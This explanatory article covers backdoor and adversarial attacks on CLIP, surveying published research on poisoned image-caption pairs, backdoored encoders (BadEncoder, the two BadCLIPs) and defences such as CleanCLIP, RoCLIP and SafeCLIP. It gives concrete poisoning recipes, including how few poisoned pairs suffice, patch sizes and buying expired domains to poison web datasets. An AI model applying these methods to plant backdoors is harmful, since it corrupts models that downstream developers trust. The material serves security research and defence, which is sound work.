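# Backdoor attacks on CLIP with image triggers, adversarial patches and learned prompts

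## How CLIP works, and what backdoors and adversarial patches do to it

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training, is a machine-learning model that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. OpenAI released it with its trained weights in 2021, and developers reuse those weights in image classifiers, search systems and other tools. A backdoor attack on CLIP plants a hidden behaviour in the model or in a component trained for it. The model works normally on ordinary images, but when an image contains the trigger, a particular patch or noise pattern, it returns the answer the attacker chose. An adversarial patch also causes errors, but the attacker computes it against a model that nobody has tampered with. Most published attacks put their pattern in the image, and a few work through text.

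Backdoors in CLIP are a concern because people reuse its encoders in other systems. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, showed that classifiers built on a tampered image encoder inherit its backdoor, even when the people building them do nothing wrong. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to study backdoors in models that learn from images and text together. More recently, *BadCLIP++* (2026) reports near-perfect attack success in tests that covered nineteen defences, with 0.3% of the training data poisoned.

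### Two encoders and one score

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They collected the pairs with half a million search queries, taking up to 20,000 pairs per query, and used the text that already accompanied each image instead of paying people to label it.

The model consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Such a list is an embedding. To compare a picture with a sentence, CLIP takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. If $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $g(t)$ the embedding of text $t$, the similarity is

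$$s(x,t)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t)\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths.

Radford and colleagues had first tried to train the model to predict the exact words of each caption. But a 63-million-parameter language model trained this way learned to recognise the 1,000 object categories of ImageNet, a standard benchmark, three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that ignored word order. Training the model to predict only which caption belongs to which image was another four times as efficient, and they kept that task.

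The contrastive loss puts the task into a formula. Take a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs and write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. There are $N$ correct pairings, the ones with $i=j$, and $N^2-N$ wrong ones. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

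The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption $i$. Both rise when matching pairs become more similar and mismatched pairs less so. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions at every step.

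The temperature $\tau$ divides every similarity, so a small $\tau$ magnifies small differences. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07. Training became unstable without a limit on the magnification, so Radford and colleagues capped it at a factor of 100, which keeps $\tau$ from falling below 0.01.

This loss treats a caption as correct if it came with the image, whether or not it is true. Anyone who can add pairs to the training data therefore decides which captions count as correct in those pairs.

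### What people do with a trained CLIP

The best-known use is zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled training images. The developer writes one short text per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP embeds the texts once and stores the results. For each new image $x$ the model then computes its similarity with every class text $t_i$ and converts the similarities into probabilities:

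$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{e^{s(x,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s(x,t_k)/\tau}}.$$

In an invented example, a photo of a dog has similarity 0.27 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.21 with "a photo of a banana", and the temperature is 0.01. Dividing the gap of 0.06 by the temperature gives 6, and $e^6$ is about 403, so the odds are roughly 400 to 1 for dog. A trigger added to the corner of the photo then raises the banana similarity to 0.31 without changing the dog similarity. Banana now leads by 0.04, which becomes 4 after the division, and $e^4$ is about 55, so the odds are about 55 to 1 for banana. Adding a thousand more classes would spread the probability over more candidates but would not change the odds between these two.

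The low temperature of a trained CLIP greatly magnifies small differences in similarity. At the starting value of 0.07, the untouched photo would give odds of only about 2.4 to 1 for dog. With the trained temperature, an attacker who can shift a similarity by 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, can turn a confident right answer into a confident wrong one.

Zero-shot classification works well enough for people to rely on it. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet in 2021, matching the original supervised ResNet-50 without using the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. Accuracy also depends on the wording of the class texts. Putting the class name into "A photo of a {label}." added 1.3 points over the bare name, and averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5. Bare names do worse partly because some are ambiguous. For example, ImageNet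 has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds.

A developer who has labelled images may prefer a linear probe, which is a simple linear classifier trained on the frozen image encoder's embeddings of those images. The probe does not use the text encoder. In Radford and colleagues' tests, zero-shot CLIP did about as well on average as a probe trained on four labelled examples per class, but on most datasets it scored 10 to 25 points lower than a probe trained on the full labelled set.

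In retrieval, the system ranks a collection of images by their similarity to a user's text query, or ranks captions by their similarity to an image.

Prompt learning replaces the hand-written words around the class name with context vectors, which the developer trains on a few labelled images per class while CLIP's own weights stay fixed. *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared several such methods on eleven datasets. CoOp, the first of them for models like CLIP, averaged 82.7% accuracy on the classes it was trained on, while hand-written prompts averaged 69.3%. On unseen classes, CoOp averaged 63.2% and hand-written prompts 74.2%. Its successor, CoCoOp, adds a small network that adjusts the context vectors to each image. It averaged 80.5% on the trained classes and 71.7% on the unseen ones. Bai and colleagues hide their backdoor in this added network.

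*Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) points out that all these systems use one of three outputs: the image embedding, the text embedding, or the score that combines them. A linear probe uses only the image embedding, while zero-shot classification and retrieval use the score. Tampering with one encoder may therefore affect one system but not another.

### Tampered model or tampered input

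An attacker can make CLIP classify the dog photo as a banana in two ways, which differ in what the attacker changes and when.

In an adversarial example attack, the attacker changes the input to an unmodified model at the time of use. The attacker uses that model, or a similar one, to compute a change to the image that pushes its embedding in a harmful direction. The change may be faint noise over the whole image or a visible patch in one corner. A single patch that causes errors on many different images is called a universal adversarial patch.

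In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes the model, or a component trained for it, before anyone uses it. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in their survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, define backdoors as training-time attacks that leave accuracy on clean data high and cause misbehaviour only when the trigger is present. The trigger can be as simple as the white square used in BadEncoder. A white square in the corner of the dog photo would have very little effect on an untouched CLIP, because a model has to be trained to associate the square with "banana".

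This suggests testing a trigger by putting it on an image and showing the image to a clean copy of the model. Xiang and colleagues ran something close to this test on three published backdoors, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. BadEncoder's trigger produced the attacker's chosen class 9.9% of the time with clean encoders, about what chance would give, and 99.98% of the time with poisoned ones. For the attack in *BadCLIP* by Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), the rates were 9.9% and 99.9%. For the attack by Bai and colleagues, the rate was 10.0% with the trigger alone and 100% with the trigger and the poisoned prompt component together.

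Liang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues optimise their triggers, as one would an adversarial patch, rather than using arbitrary white squares. Liang and colleagues also steer theirs towards the embedding of the target class. In Xiang and colleagues' reproduction, these triggers did not work on a clean model, at least on CIFAR-10, so both attacks depend on the change to the model and "backdoor" is the right word for them.

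Targeted poisoning is closely related to backdoors. The attacker corrupts the training data so that the model gets one chosen image wrong, and that image needs no patch. Carlini and Terzis study both attacks and distinguish them by the trigger, since a backdoor affects any image that carries the attacker's patch.

*CleanCLIP* (Bansal et al., 2023), a defence paper, traces the basic recipe to an attack that predates CLIP. That attack targeted ordinary image classifiers by stamping a small patch on some training images and changing their labels to the target class. Later versions were harder for a person to notice because they blended a pattern into the whole image or slightly warped the image. CLIP's training images have captions instead of labels, so an attacker using this recipe changes the captions.

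### Four points of entry

An attacker can compromise a CLIP system by poisoning its training data. Developers scrape image-caption pairs from the web, and Carlini and Terzis stress that no person reviews them before training. The attacker needs no access to the model, but cannot be sure that the poisoned pairs will end up in the dataset or know how the victim will train on them.

An attacker who can modify an encoder's weights before they are released has much more control. Jia and colleagues describe two such attackers. One is a provider who tampers with its own encoder before sharing it, and the other is a third party who downloads a clean encoder, adds a backdoor and republishes it, for example on GitHub. They acknowledge that this threatens only people who get their encoder from an untrusted source. Liang and colleagues assume the same kind of access, but say their method can also work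 through data poisoning alone.

Learned prompts give attackers a newer way to plant a backdoor. A customer might take genuine CLIP weights from OpenAI and pay an outside service to adapt the model through prompt learning. Bai and colleagues consider a malicious service that leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and hides the backdoor in the component that produces the prompts, so comparing the weights with the official release would not reveal it.

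Finally, the attacker may have access only to the input. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AdvCLIP*, assume an attacker who downloads or buys the same public encoder as the victim but knows nothing about the victim's task or data. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Mutual-modality Adversarial Attack with Semantic Perturbation*, assume an attacker with even less, who develops the attack on CLIP as a surrogate (stand-in) model and then uses it against other image classifiers without access to their internals. Sourcing data and weights carefully does not prevent either attack, because neither tampers with the victim's model.

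### Sorting the five papers

The literature often groups these five papers together as image-based attacks on CLIP and mixes up their labels. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper about attacks through text, lists Ye, Liang, Zhou and Bai as examples of image-based backdoor attacks, and cites BadEncoder elsewhere among work on poisoning and backdoors. All five attacks are image-based, but only three are backdoor attacks. Zhou and colleagues call theirs adversarial examples, and Ye and colleagues call theirs adversarial attacks.

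| Paper | What the attacker changes | When | Intended result | Backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, BadEncoder | Weights of the image encoder | Before the victim downloads it | Triggered images go to the target class | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues, BadCLIP | CLIP's weights, through training on poisoned pairs | Before release, or during the victim's own training | Triggered images go to the target class | Yes |
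| Bai and colleagues, BadCLIP | The component that generates prompts | During prompt learning | Triggered images go to the target class | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, AdvCLIP | The input image, with one patch for all images | At the time of use | Any wrong answer | No |
| Ye and colleagues | The input image, with faint noise | At the time of use | Any wrong answer, from models other than CLIP too | No |

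The attacks also differ in their intended results. The three backdoors are targeted, meaning the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, whereas the two adversarial attacks succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. This difference is specific to these papers, since adversarial examples can also target a chosen class.

Liang's and Bai's groups independently chose the name BadCLIP for unrelated methods, so it is safer to call them "Liang BadCLIP" and "Bai BadCLIP". Citation dates also vary, depending on whether the preprint or the conference version is cited. These dates are 2021 and 2022 for BadEncoder, and 2023 and 2024 for both BadCLIPs and the paper by Ye and colleagues.

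### What the numbers measure

Backdoor papers usually report two figures. One is clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without a trigger, which a stealthy attack should barely change. Jia and colleagues call it "clean accuracy" for a classifier built on an untouched encoder and "backdoored accuracy" for one built on the tampered encoder. In most of their tests, the two differ by less than a percentage point.

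The other figure is the attack success rate (ASR), which in backdoor papers is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. It needs a baseline, because a clean model will also assign some of those inputs to the target class. In Jia and colleagues' tests on STL10, a set of photos in ten categories, a classifier put 10.38% of triggered images in the target class with a clean encoder and 99.73% with the backdoored one. On SVHN, a set of house-number digits, the baseline was 37.53%, because the target class, the digit one, is the most common digit in the data. An ASR of 40% would therefore be about 30 percentage points above the baseline on STL10, but only about 2.5 points above it on SVHN.

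For retrieval, the usual measure is Hit@k, the share of triggered queries with a target item in the top $k$ results. Hit@1 is the strictest version, since the target has to come first.

In the AdvCLIP paper, Zhou and colleagues use ASR differently, to mean the drop in accuracy that the patch causes, or the drop in retrieval score when the task is retrieval. For classification, this ASR cannot exceed the accuracy before the attack. On a classification task built from the Wikipedia dataset, the patch left one CLIP variant misclassifying 96.00% of the images, which the paper reports separately as the fooling rate, but the ASR was 59.68%. Together, the two figures imply that the classifier was right only about 64% of the time before the attack. ASR in this sense can also be negative, as it was for several older attacks in the paper's comparison, whose noise slightly improved retrieval.

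BadEncoder's 99.73% is the share of images classified as a chosen class, while AdvCLIP's 59.68% is a loss of accuracy in percentage points. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that BadEncoder is the stronger attack.

Ye and colleagues mostly report accuracy after the attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. For example, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet fell from 76.5% to 25.3%. This drop of 51.2 points is an ASR as AdvCLIP defines it, so the two adversarial attacks can at least be compared on one scale. The comparison is still rough, because Zhou and colleagues attack classifiers built on CLIP's own encoder, while this ResNet-50 is a separate network that the attacker never saw.

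## Carlini and Terzis's poisoned image-caption pairs

In 2021 Carlini and Terzis were the first to backdoor a CLIP-style model, which they did by adding a few hundred altered image-caption pairs to its training data. They adapted an earlier method for attacking ordinary classifiers, using captions instead of labels, and measured how few altered pairs the attack needs.

### How training ties the patch to a class

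Suppose the target class is "banana". The attacker puts the same small checkerboard patch on a set of unrelated photos and replaces every caption with one about bananas. Carlini and Terzis got their captions by searching the training data for ones that contained the class name. This crude search returned some poor matches, such as a caption about a hoop on the side of a house for "basketball", but most of the captions fitted and the attack still worked.

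The contrastive loss does the rest. Write $u_i$ and $v_j$ for the embeddings of image $i$ and caption $j$, scaled to length 1, and $p_{ij}$ for the probability the model assigns to caption $j$ given image $i$. The half of the loss that picks a caption for each image pushes the image's embedding in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\left(v_i-\sum_{j}p_{ij}\,v_j\right),$$

which points towards the image's own caption and away from the captions the model currently rates as likely. A patched photo of a dog with a banana caption therefore moves towards "banana".

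Whether that push attaches to the dog or to the patch depends on the rest of the data. Thousands of clean dog photos with dog captions counteract the push on the dog, but no clean image carries the patch, so nothing counteracts the push on the patch. Over many poisoned pairs, the clean examples outweigh the pushes on dogs, bridges and kitchens, while the pushes on the patch add up. The images have to vary because if every poisoned pair used the same dog photo, the encoder could lower the loss by recognising that photo, and the patch might have no effect on any other image. Targeted poisoning exploits this by pairing one photo with many captions of the wrong class.

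The captions also have to vary. Training can lower the loss by changing the text encoder so that it embeds the banana captions closer to the patched images, which would leave the image encoder without a backdoor. This can't happen in an ordinary classifier, because its labels are fixed. Carlini and Terzis argue that when the captions are diverse, it is simpler for the model to change how it embeds the poisoned image than how it embeds every caption.

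Measurements of poisoned encoders fit this account. In Carlini and Terzis's model, two random clean images had a similarity of about 0.1, but two random images with the patch had a similarity of 0.78, five standard deviations higher. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal and colleagues compared photos with copies that had a trigger pattern blended into the whole image. The similarity between a photo and its copy was about 0.8 in a clean model but about 0.19 in a poisoned one, so the trigger had displaced most of the information about the photo in the encoder's output.

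### How few pairs it takes

Carlini and Terzis ran most of their tests on Conceptual Captions, or CC3M, a set of 3 million captioned images from the web. For each test, they trained an open-source version of CLIP from scratch with a ResNet-50 image encoder. With 300 patched images, 0.01% of the data, the backdoor reached an ASR of 50% in zero-shot classification. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy on clean images. Comparable attacks on ordinary classifiers had needed about 1% of the training data, which would be millions of images in CLIP's training set of 400 million pairs.

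Targeted poisoning needed far less poisoned data. With three poisoned pairs out of 3 million, or 0.0001%, the model misclassified a chosen image as a chosen ImageNet class 40% of the time. With 15 poisoned pairs out of 15 million, the attack succeeded 20% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues far exceeded the 50% figure when they repeated the patch attack on CC3M with "banana" as the target class. Their ASR was 95.26% with 75 poisoned pairs, 98.1% with 300 and 99.94% with 1,500. They trained for 64 epochs (passes through the data) compared with Carlini and Terzis's 30, used much smaller batches, and wrote stock captions such as "a photo of a banana". Neither paper shows which of these differences matters.

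Carlini and Terzis's backdoor experiments took nearly 10,000 GPU-hours, so for finer comparisons they switched to a measure that needs less compute. They call it the backdoor z-score, and it is the number of standard deviations by which the similarity between patched images exceeds the similarity between clean ones.

With 75 poisoned pairs and images of 224×224 pixels, the attack failed with a 2×2 patch and began to work with a 4×4 patch. The score rose with patch size up to 16×16, about half a percent of the image. Larger patches did no better, and the effect may have weakened at 32×32.

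The best placement for the patch depends on the number of poisoned pairs. With 75 pairs, a patch always in the same corner gave a score of 2.5, while a patch in random places had almost no effect. Above about 300 pairs, random placement worked much better, and the trigger then worked wherever it appeared in a test image.

Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did (scores ranged from 0.3 to 5.4), and one with 30 million always did.

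Adding clean data gave surprisingly little protection. With 300 poisoned pairs, the attack worked equally well whether the dataset held 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75, it stayed effective up to about a million pairs and then weakened. So the number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share of the data, at least once there are enough of them. Carlini and Terzis tested backdoors only up to 3 million pairs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, later found the same pattern in language models, over training sets from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

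### Whether outsiders can get pairs into the data

A few hundred poisoned pairs are a threat only if an outsider can get them into the training data. For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many public image-text datasets publish only captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some of these addresses are on domains whose registration has lapsed. Anyone can buy such a domain and serve a different image from the listed address.

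In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million pairs, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains, and in 2023 an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the list for $60. Some domains in COYO-700M had already expired when it came out, because compiling the list had taken nearly a year, and $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it that day. To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

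An attacker who buys domains controls the images but not the captions, which is less control than Carlini and Terzis had assumed. To test whether it is enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M whose captions already mentioned the class they wanted. With 1,000 images replaced, 0.00025% of the data, the trained model misclassified the targeted image as intended 60% of the time. Yao and colleagues later studied an attacker who works through the captions instead.

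This test is the closest to the scale of the original CLIP, and it provides evidence for the threat, with two qualifications. The poisoning targeted single images, so the result does not establish that a patch backdoor would work under the same limits. The attack also used 1,000 images, whereas three pairs had achieved a 40% success rate on CC3M. The larger dataset and the loss of control over captions could each explain part of that difference.

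Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found none in LAION-400M and one in CC3M, a domain whose new owner was serving advertisements. Bad pairs can also get into a dataset without an attacker. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports an unintentional backdoor in the original CC3M data and the same backdoor in a popular model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP.

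Dataset maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, so that downloaders can discard altered files. Six of the datasets adopted hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. However, this check also discards images that websites have only resized or re-encoded, which happens often. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small edits would keep more of them, but attackers can craft images to fool it.

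Hashes also don't protect against material that was already malicious when the maintainer first collected it. The newest measurement of this route, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in a language model's training data. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comment sections, 71.9% of simulated comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters, which together gives about 0.13% of pages. The figure does not carry over to CLIP, because a poisoned pair needs an image and a caption that survive collection together, and Graf and colleagues tested only text. Their result for advertisements also shows that placing content on someone else's page does not guarantee that it enters a training set. Almost no ad content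 would, because it does not appear in the text that crawlers save.

### CleanCLIP: removing the link afterwards

The first defence against backdoors in CLIP-style models came in 2023. CleanCLIP takes a model that may already contain a backdoor and fine-tunes it on image-caption pairs that the defender trusts. Fine-tuning on clean pairs with the usual contrastive loss does almost nothing, so Bansal and colleagues added a loss within each modality, one for images and one for texts. For images, let $\tilde u_i$ be the embedding of an altered copy of image $i$, with its colours or geometry changed. The added loss is

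$$-\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot\tilde u_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u_i\cdot\tilde u_k/\tau}},$$

averaged over the batch. It is small when each image lies close to its own altered copy and far from the copies of other images. The text loss does the same with captions, altered for example by swapping in synonyms.

The reasoning is that the encoder linked the patch to "banana" because this helped it match images with captions. The loss between images doesn't use captions, so the encoder has to record what distinguishes one photo from another, and the link doesn't help with that. The trusted images contain no patches, so no training step corrects the link directly. It fades as the encoder's weights shift towards the content of the images. The usual contrastive loss probably fails alone because the poisoned model already matches clean images with their captions, which leaves little to change.

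Bansal and colleagues tested each part separately on a model with 1,500 poisoned pairs in its CC3M training data, using 100,000 trusted pairs for the fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning on clean pairs | Clean accuracy on ImageNet | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.06% | 99.94% |
| Contrastive loss only | 18.49% | 99.8% |
| Within-modality losses only | 13.05% | 0.9% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18.10% | 10.46% |

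Used alone, the within-modality losses remove the backdoor but also damage the image-text alignment that zero-shot classification depends on. Adding the contrastive loss preserves that alignment. For the blended trigger, combining the losses raised the similarity between a photo and its triggered copy from about 0.19 to about 0.7, near the clean model's 0.8.

The amount of trusted data makes a large difference against patches. With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch attack, whose trigger is the easiest of these for a person to notice, still had an ASR of 53%. The ASR had fallen to 5.9% for a blended pattern and 0.16% for a warping trigger.

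CC3M models are weak classifiers, so Bansal and colleagues also poisoned OpenAI's released CLIP by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them patched. The ASR reached 94.6%. CleanCLIP cut it to 17%, while accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%. In 2023, a defender with labelled images could do better with ordinary supervised training. Training the CC3M image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photos cut the patch attack's ASR to 0%, but it also turned a general-purpose model into a classifier for one task. Later that year, Liang BadCLIP introduced a trigger that, unlike these earlier ones, was designed to survive fine-tuning, and it largely withstood CleanCLIP.

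### RoCLIP and SafeCLIP: intervening during pre-training

CleanCLIP's added losses do little when the training data still contains the poisoned pairs. When Bansal and colleagues used them during pre-training, the patch attack still had an ASR of 90.72%. A defender who trains a model from scratch on web data therefore needs another way to keep it from learning to associate the trigger with the target.

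Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) proposed a defense called RoCLIP in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. Early in training, similarity rises faster for clean pairs than for poisoned ones, because clean pairs reinforce each other: many dog photos come with dog captions. So in every third epoch, RoCLIP replaces each image's caption with the one most similar to the image in a changing random pool about 2% the size of the dataset. A clean dog photo is matched with another dog caption. A patched dog photo with a banana caption also tends to be matched with a dog caption, or with an irrelevant one, which weakens its link to "banana". The remaining epochs use the usual pairs, since captions from the pool fit less well than an image's own. RoCLIP also randomly alters images and captions throughout training.

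On a million pairs from CC3M, 150 of them patched, RoCLIP cut the backdoor's ASR from 78% to 0% and the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5%. The pool may contribute less to the backdoor result than its place in the method suggests. In a smaller test on 100,000 pairs, the random alterations alone cut the backdoor's ASR from 42.3% to 0.33%, and the pool alone cut it to 0.67%. The pool did help against targeted poisoning, which succeeded 0% of the time with the pool, compared with 12.5% with the alterations alone.

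Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman followed their earlier RoCLIP with SafeCLIP in *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023). SafeCLIP tries to keep poisoned pairs out of the contrastive loss. It begins with five epochs of within-modality training, which groups a patched cat photo with other cat photos and its plane caption with other plane captions, so the two start far apart. It then applies the contrastive loss to all the data once, at a learning rate just high enough to bring large groups of matching images and captions together. After this warm-up, most clean pairs have a higher similarity than the poisoned ones.

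The method then fits two overlapping bell curves to the similarities and marks a pair as safe if it belongs to the higher-similarity curve with a probability above 0.9. It trains on safe pairs with the contrastive loss and on all other pairs with only the within-modality losses, which never connect an image to its caption. The safe set starts small, at about 11% of the data in one test on a million pairs, and grows by one percentage point per epoch. In that test, poisoned pairs made up 0.05% of the full data but only 0.000375% of the safe set.

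The low-rate pass has to be brief. In one ablation, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set after one pass, compared with 12.28% after no pass and 6.8% after two. Without a pass, images and captions were not yet aligned well enough to compare, and after two, the model had begun to learn the poisoned pairs.

On CC3M in 2023, SafeCLIP cut the success rate of the patch attack from 100% to 0% and that of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 0%, with average accuracy slightly above that of undefended training. RoCLIP stopped the same attacks but lost nearly 10 points of zero-shot accuracy on average, although its own paper reported little loss. Two differences in set-up help explain the discrepancy. RoCLIP had to use its caption pool every second epoch against this heavier poisoning, and it trained for 24 epochs while the other models trained for 48.

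In the SafeCLIP tests, the patch attack on undefended models succeeded 100% of the time on CC3M, 31% on MSCOCO and 1.3% on Visual Genome, with 0.05% of the data poisoned each time. MSCOCO and Visual Genome are much smaller than CC3M, so the same percentage means far fewer poisoned pairs. This is consistent with Carlini and Terzis's finding that the number of poisoned pairs matters. SafeCLIP's 0% on Visual Genome is weak evidence that it stops patch attacks, since the attack rarely worked there even without a defense.

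In the published tests covered here, neither defence was tested on more than 3 million pairs, and both require the defender to control the training run. The later *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) re-pairs images and captions as RoCLIP does, but with a different matching method. It also assumes that the attacker can alter only the data.

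Other researchers try to remove the poisoned pairs from the dataset. Huang and colleagues found that these pairs sit in unusually sparse neighbourhoods of a poisoned model's embeddings, where standard outlier detectors can find them. Scanning CC3M took 15 minutes on four GPUs. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters the data before training by looking for traces that the attack cannot easily avoid. Carlini and Terzis's attack needs varied images with captions about a single class, so one such trace is a group of similar captions attached to dissimilar images. Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of those set-ups, the attack then succeeded at most 1% of the time. TraceGuard still missed poison from attackers who knew how the filter worked, and it discarded good data from unpoisoned datasets.

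## BadEncoder and the altered image encoder

BadEncoder, a 2021 attack by Jia and colleagues, puts the backdoor into the encoder's weights before release. The attacker can optimise the encoder directly for the behaviour they want, without having to insert poisoned pairs into someone else's training run. Filtering the training data therefore does not protect a developer who downloads the encoder.

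Many developers are exposed to this. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, point out that most users turn to third-party encoders of uncertain origin because large encoders are expensive to train. CLIP is often a frozen component of a search system or a larger vision-language model, and according to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), defenders of such systems often have no access to the encoder's weights.

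A developer who has the weights can detect a tampered copy of OpenAI's CLIP by comparing it with the official release. This check fails if the original provider is the attacker, or if the attacker presents the encoder as an improved version, whose weights would be expected to differ.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker chooses a task, a target class and a trigger. In Jia and colleagues' main example, the task is classifying STL10 photos, the target class is "truck" and the trigger is a white square in the bottom right corner. The attacker also needs a set of unlabelled images, which can in principle be of anything, and at least one picture of a truck from the internet, called the reference image. The attacker never sees the victim's training data or influences how the victim trains the classifier.

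The older latent backdoor attack also aimed to make later classifiers inherit a backdoor, but it needed labelled images from the victim's task. Even when Jia and colleagues gave it half of STL10's test images from the classes other than "truck", its ASR was only 12.77%, compared with 99.59% for BadEncoder.

### The three parts of the objective

Let $f$ be the clean encoder and $f'$ the altered one, which starts as a copy of $f$. Let $D$ be the set of unlabelled images, $r$ the reference image and $x\oplus e$ the image $x$ with the trigger on it. With one target class and one reference image, training minimises $L_0+\lambda_1L_1+\lambda_2L_2$, where

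$$L_0=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\cos\big(f'(x\oplus e),f'(r)\big),$$

$$L_1=-\cos\big(f'(r),f(r)\big),\qquad L_2=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\cos\big(f'(x),f(x)\big).$$

$L_0$ creates the backdoor. It falls as the embeddings of triggered images move towards the embedding of the reference truck, whatever the images show. Because $L_0$ only measures how close these embeddings are, training on it alone could move them all to a region that no classifier associates with trucks.

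$L_1$ prevents this by keeping the reference image's embedding close to the one the clean encoder gave it. $L_2$ does the same for ordinary images without a trigger, so that classifiers keep their accuracy. This matters most in zero-shot classification, because BadEncoder doesn't change CLIP's text encoder. The embeddings of the class texts stay the same, so a clean photo whose embedding moved away from them could get the wrong label.

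The three goals conflict very little, because few ordinary photos have a white square in the corner. The encoder can learn to respond to the square without changing how it encodes other images.

Jia and colleagues removed each term in turn, using a classifier for STL10 and a small encoder they trained on CIFAR10. With the clean encoder, the classifier's accuracy was 76.14%.

| Term removed | Accuracy on clean images | ASR |
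|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ (triggered images move to the reference) | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| $L_1$ (reference stays in place) | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| $L_2$ (clean images stay in place) | 50.08% | 9.09% |
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |

The purpose of $L_2$ is to preserve accuracy, but surprisingly, removing it also made the attack fail. Without it, the classifier became so inaccurate that it misclassified the reference truck, and the triggered images received the same wrong label.

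### Why the attacker needs no labels from the victim's task

The victim, a developer who trains a classifier on the altered encoder, supplies the labels. The classifier learns from clean, correctly labelled photos which embeddings belong to trucks. The embeddings of the reference image and all the triggered images lie among them. The developer's photos contain no white squares, so this training doesn't correct the encoder's response to them. In zero-shot classification, the text "a photo of a truck" takes the place of the labelled photos, because CLIP already places it near pictures of trucks.

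The attack depends on the victim's classifier classifying the reference image correctly. Jia and colleagues tried three truck images separately. The attack success rate was 99.73% with one, but only 11.64% and 0.23% with the other two, which the classifier misclassified. An attacker cannot run this test on the victim's own classifier, but can reduce the risk by using several reference images. Using all three trucks together gave a success rate of 99.24%.

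### Results on OpenAI's CLIP

To attack CLIP, Jia and colleagues used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10 as their unlabelled set, because OpenAI had not released CLIP's training data. They then built two kinds of classifier on the altered encoder. One was zero-shot, and the other was a small neural network, slightly more complex than a linear probe, trained on labelled embeddings. For the trained classifiers, the trigger was a white square of 50×50 pixels, which covered about 5% of the image and had about ten times the area of the 16×16 patch that worked best for Carlini and Terzis.

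In the table, the baseline is the ASR with the clean encoder, and GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Classifier | Dataset and target class | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, altered encoder | Baseline | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | GTSRB, priority sign | 82.36% | 82.14% | 5.37% | 99.33% |
| Trained | STL10, truck | 97.09% | 96.69% | 10.00% | 99.81% |
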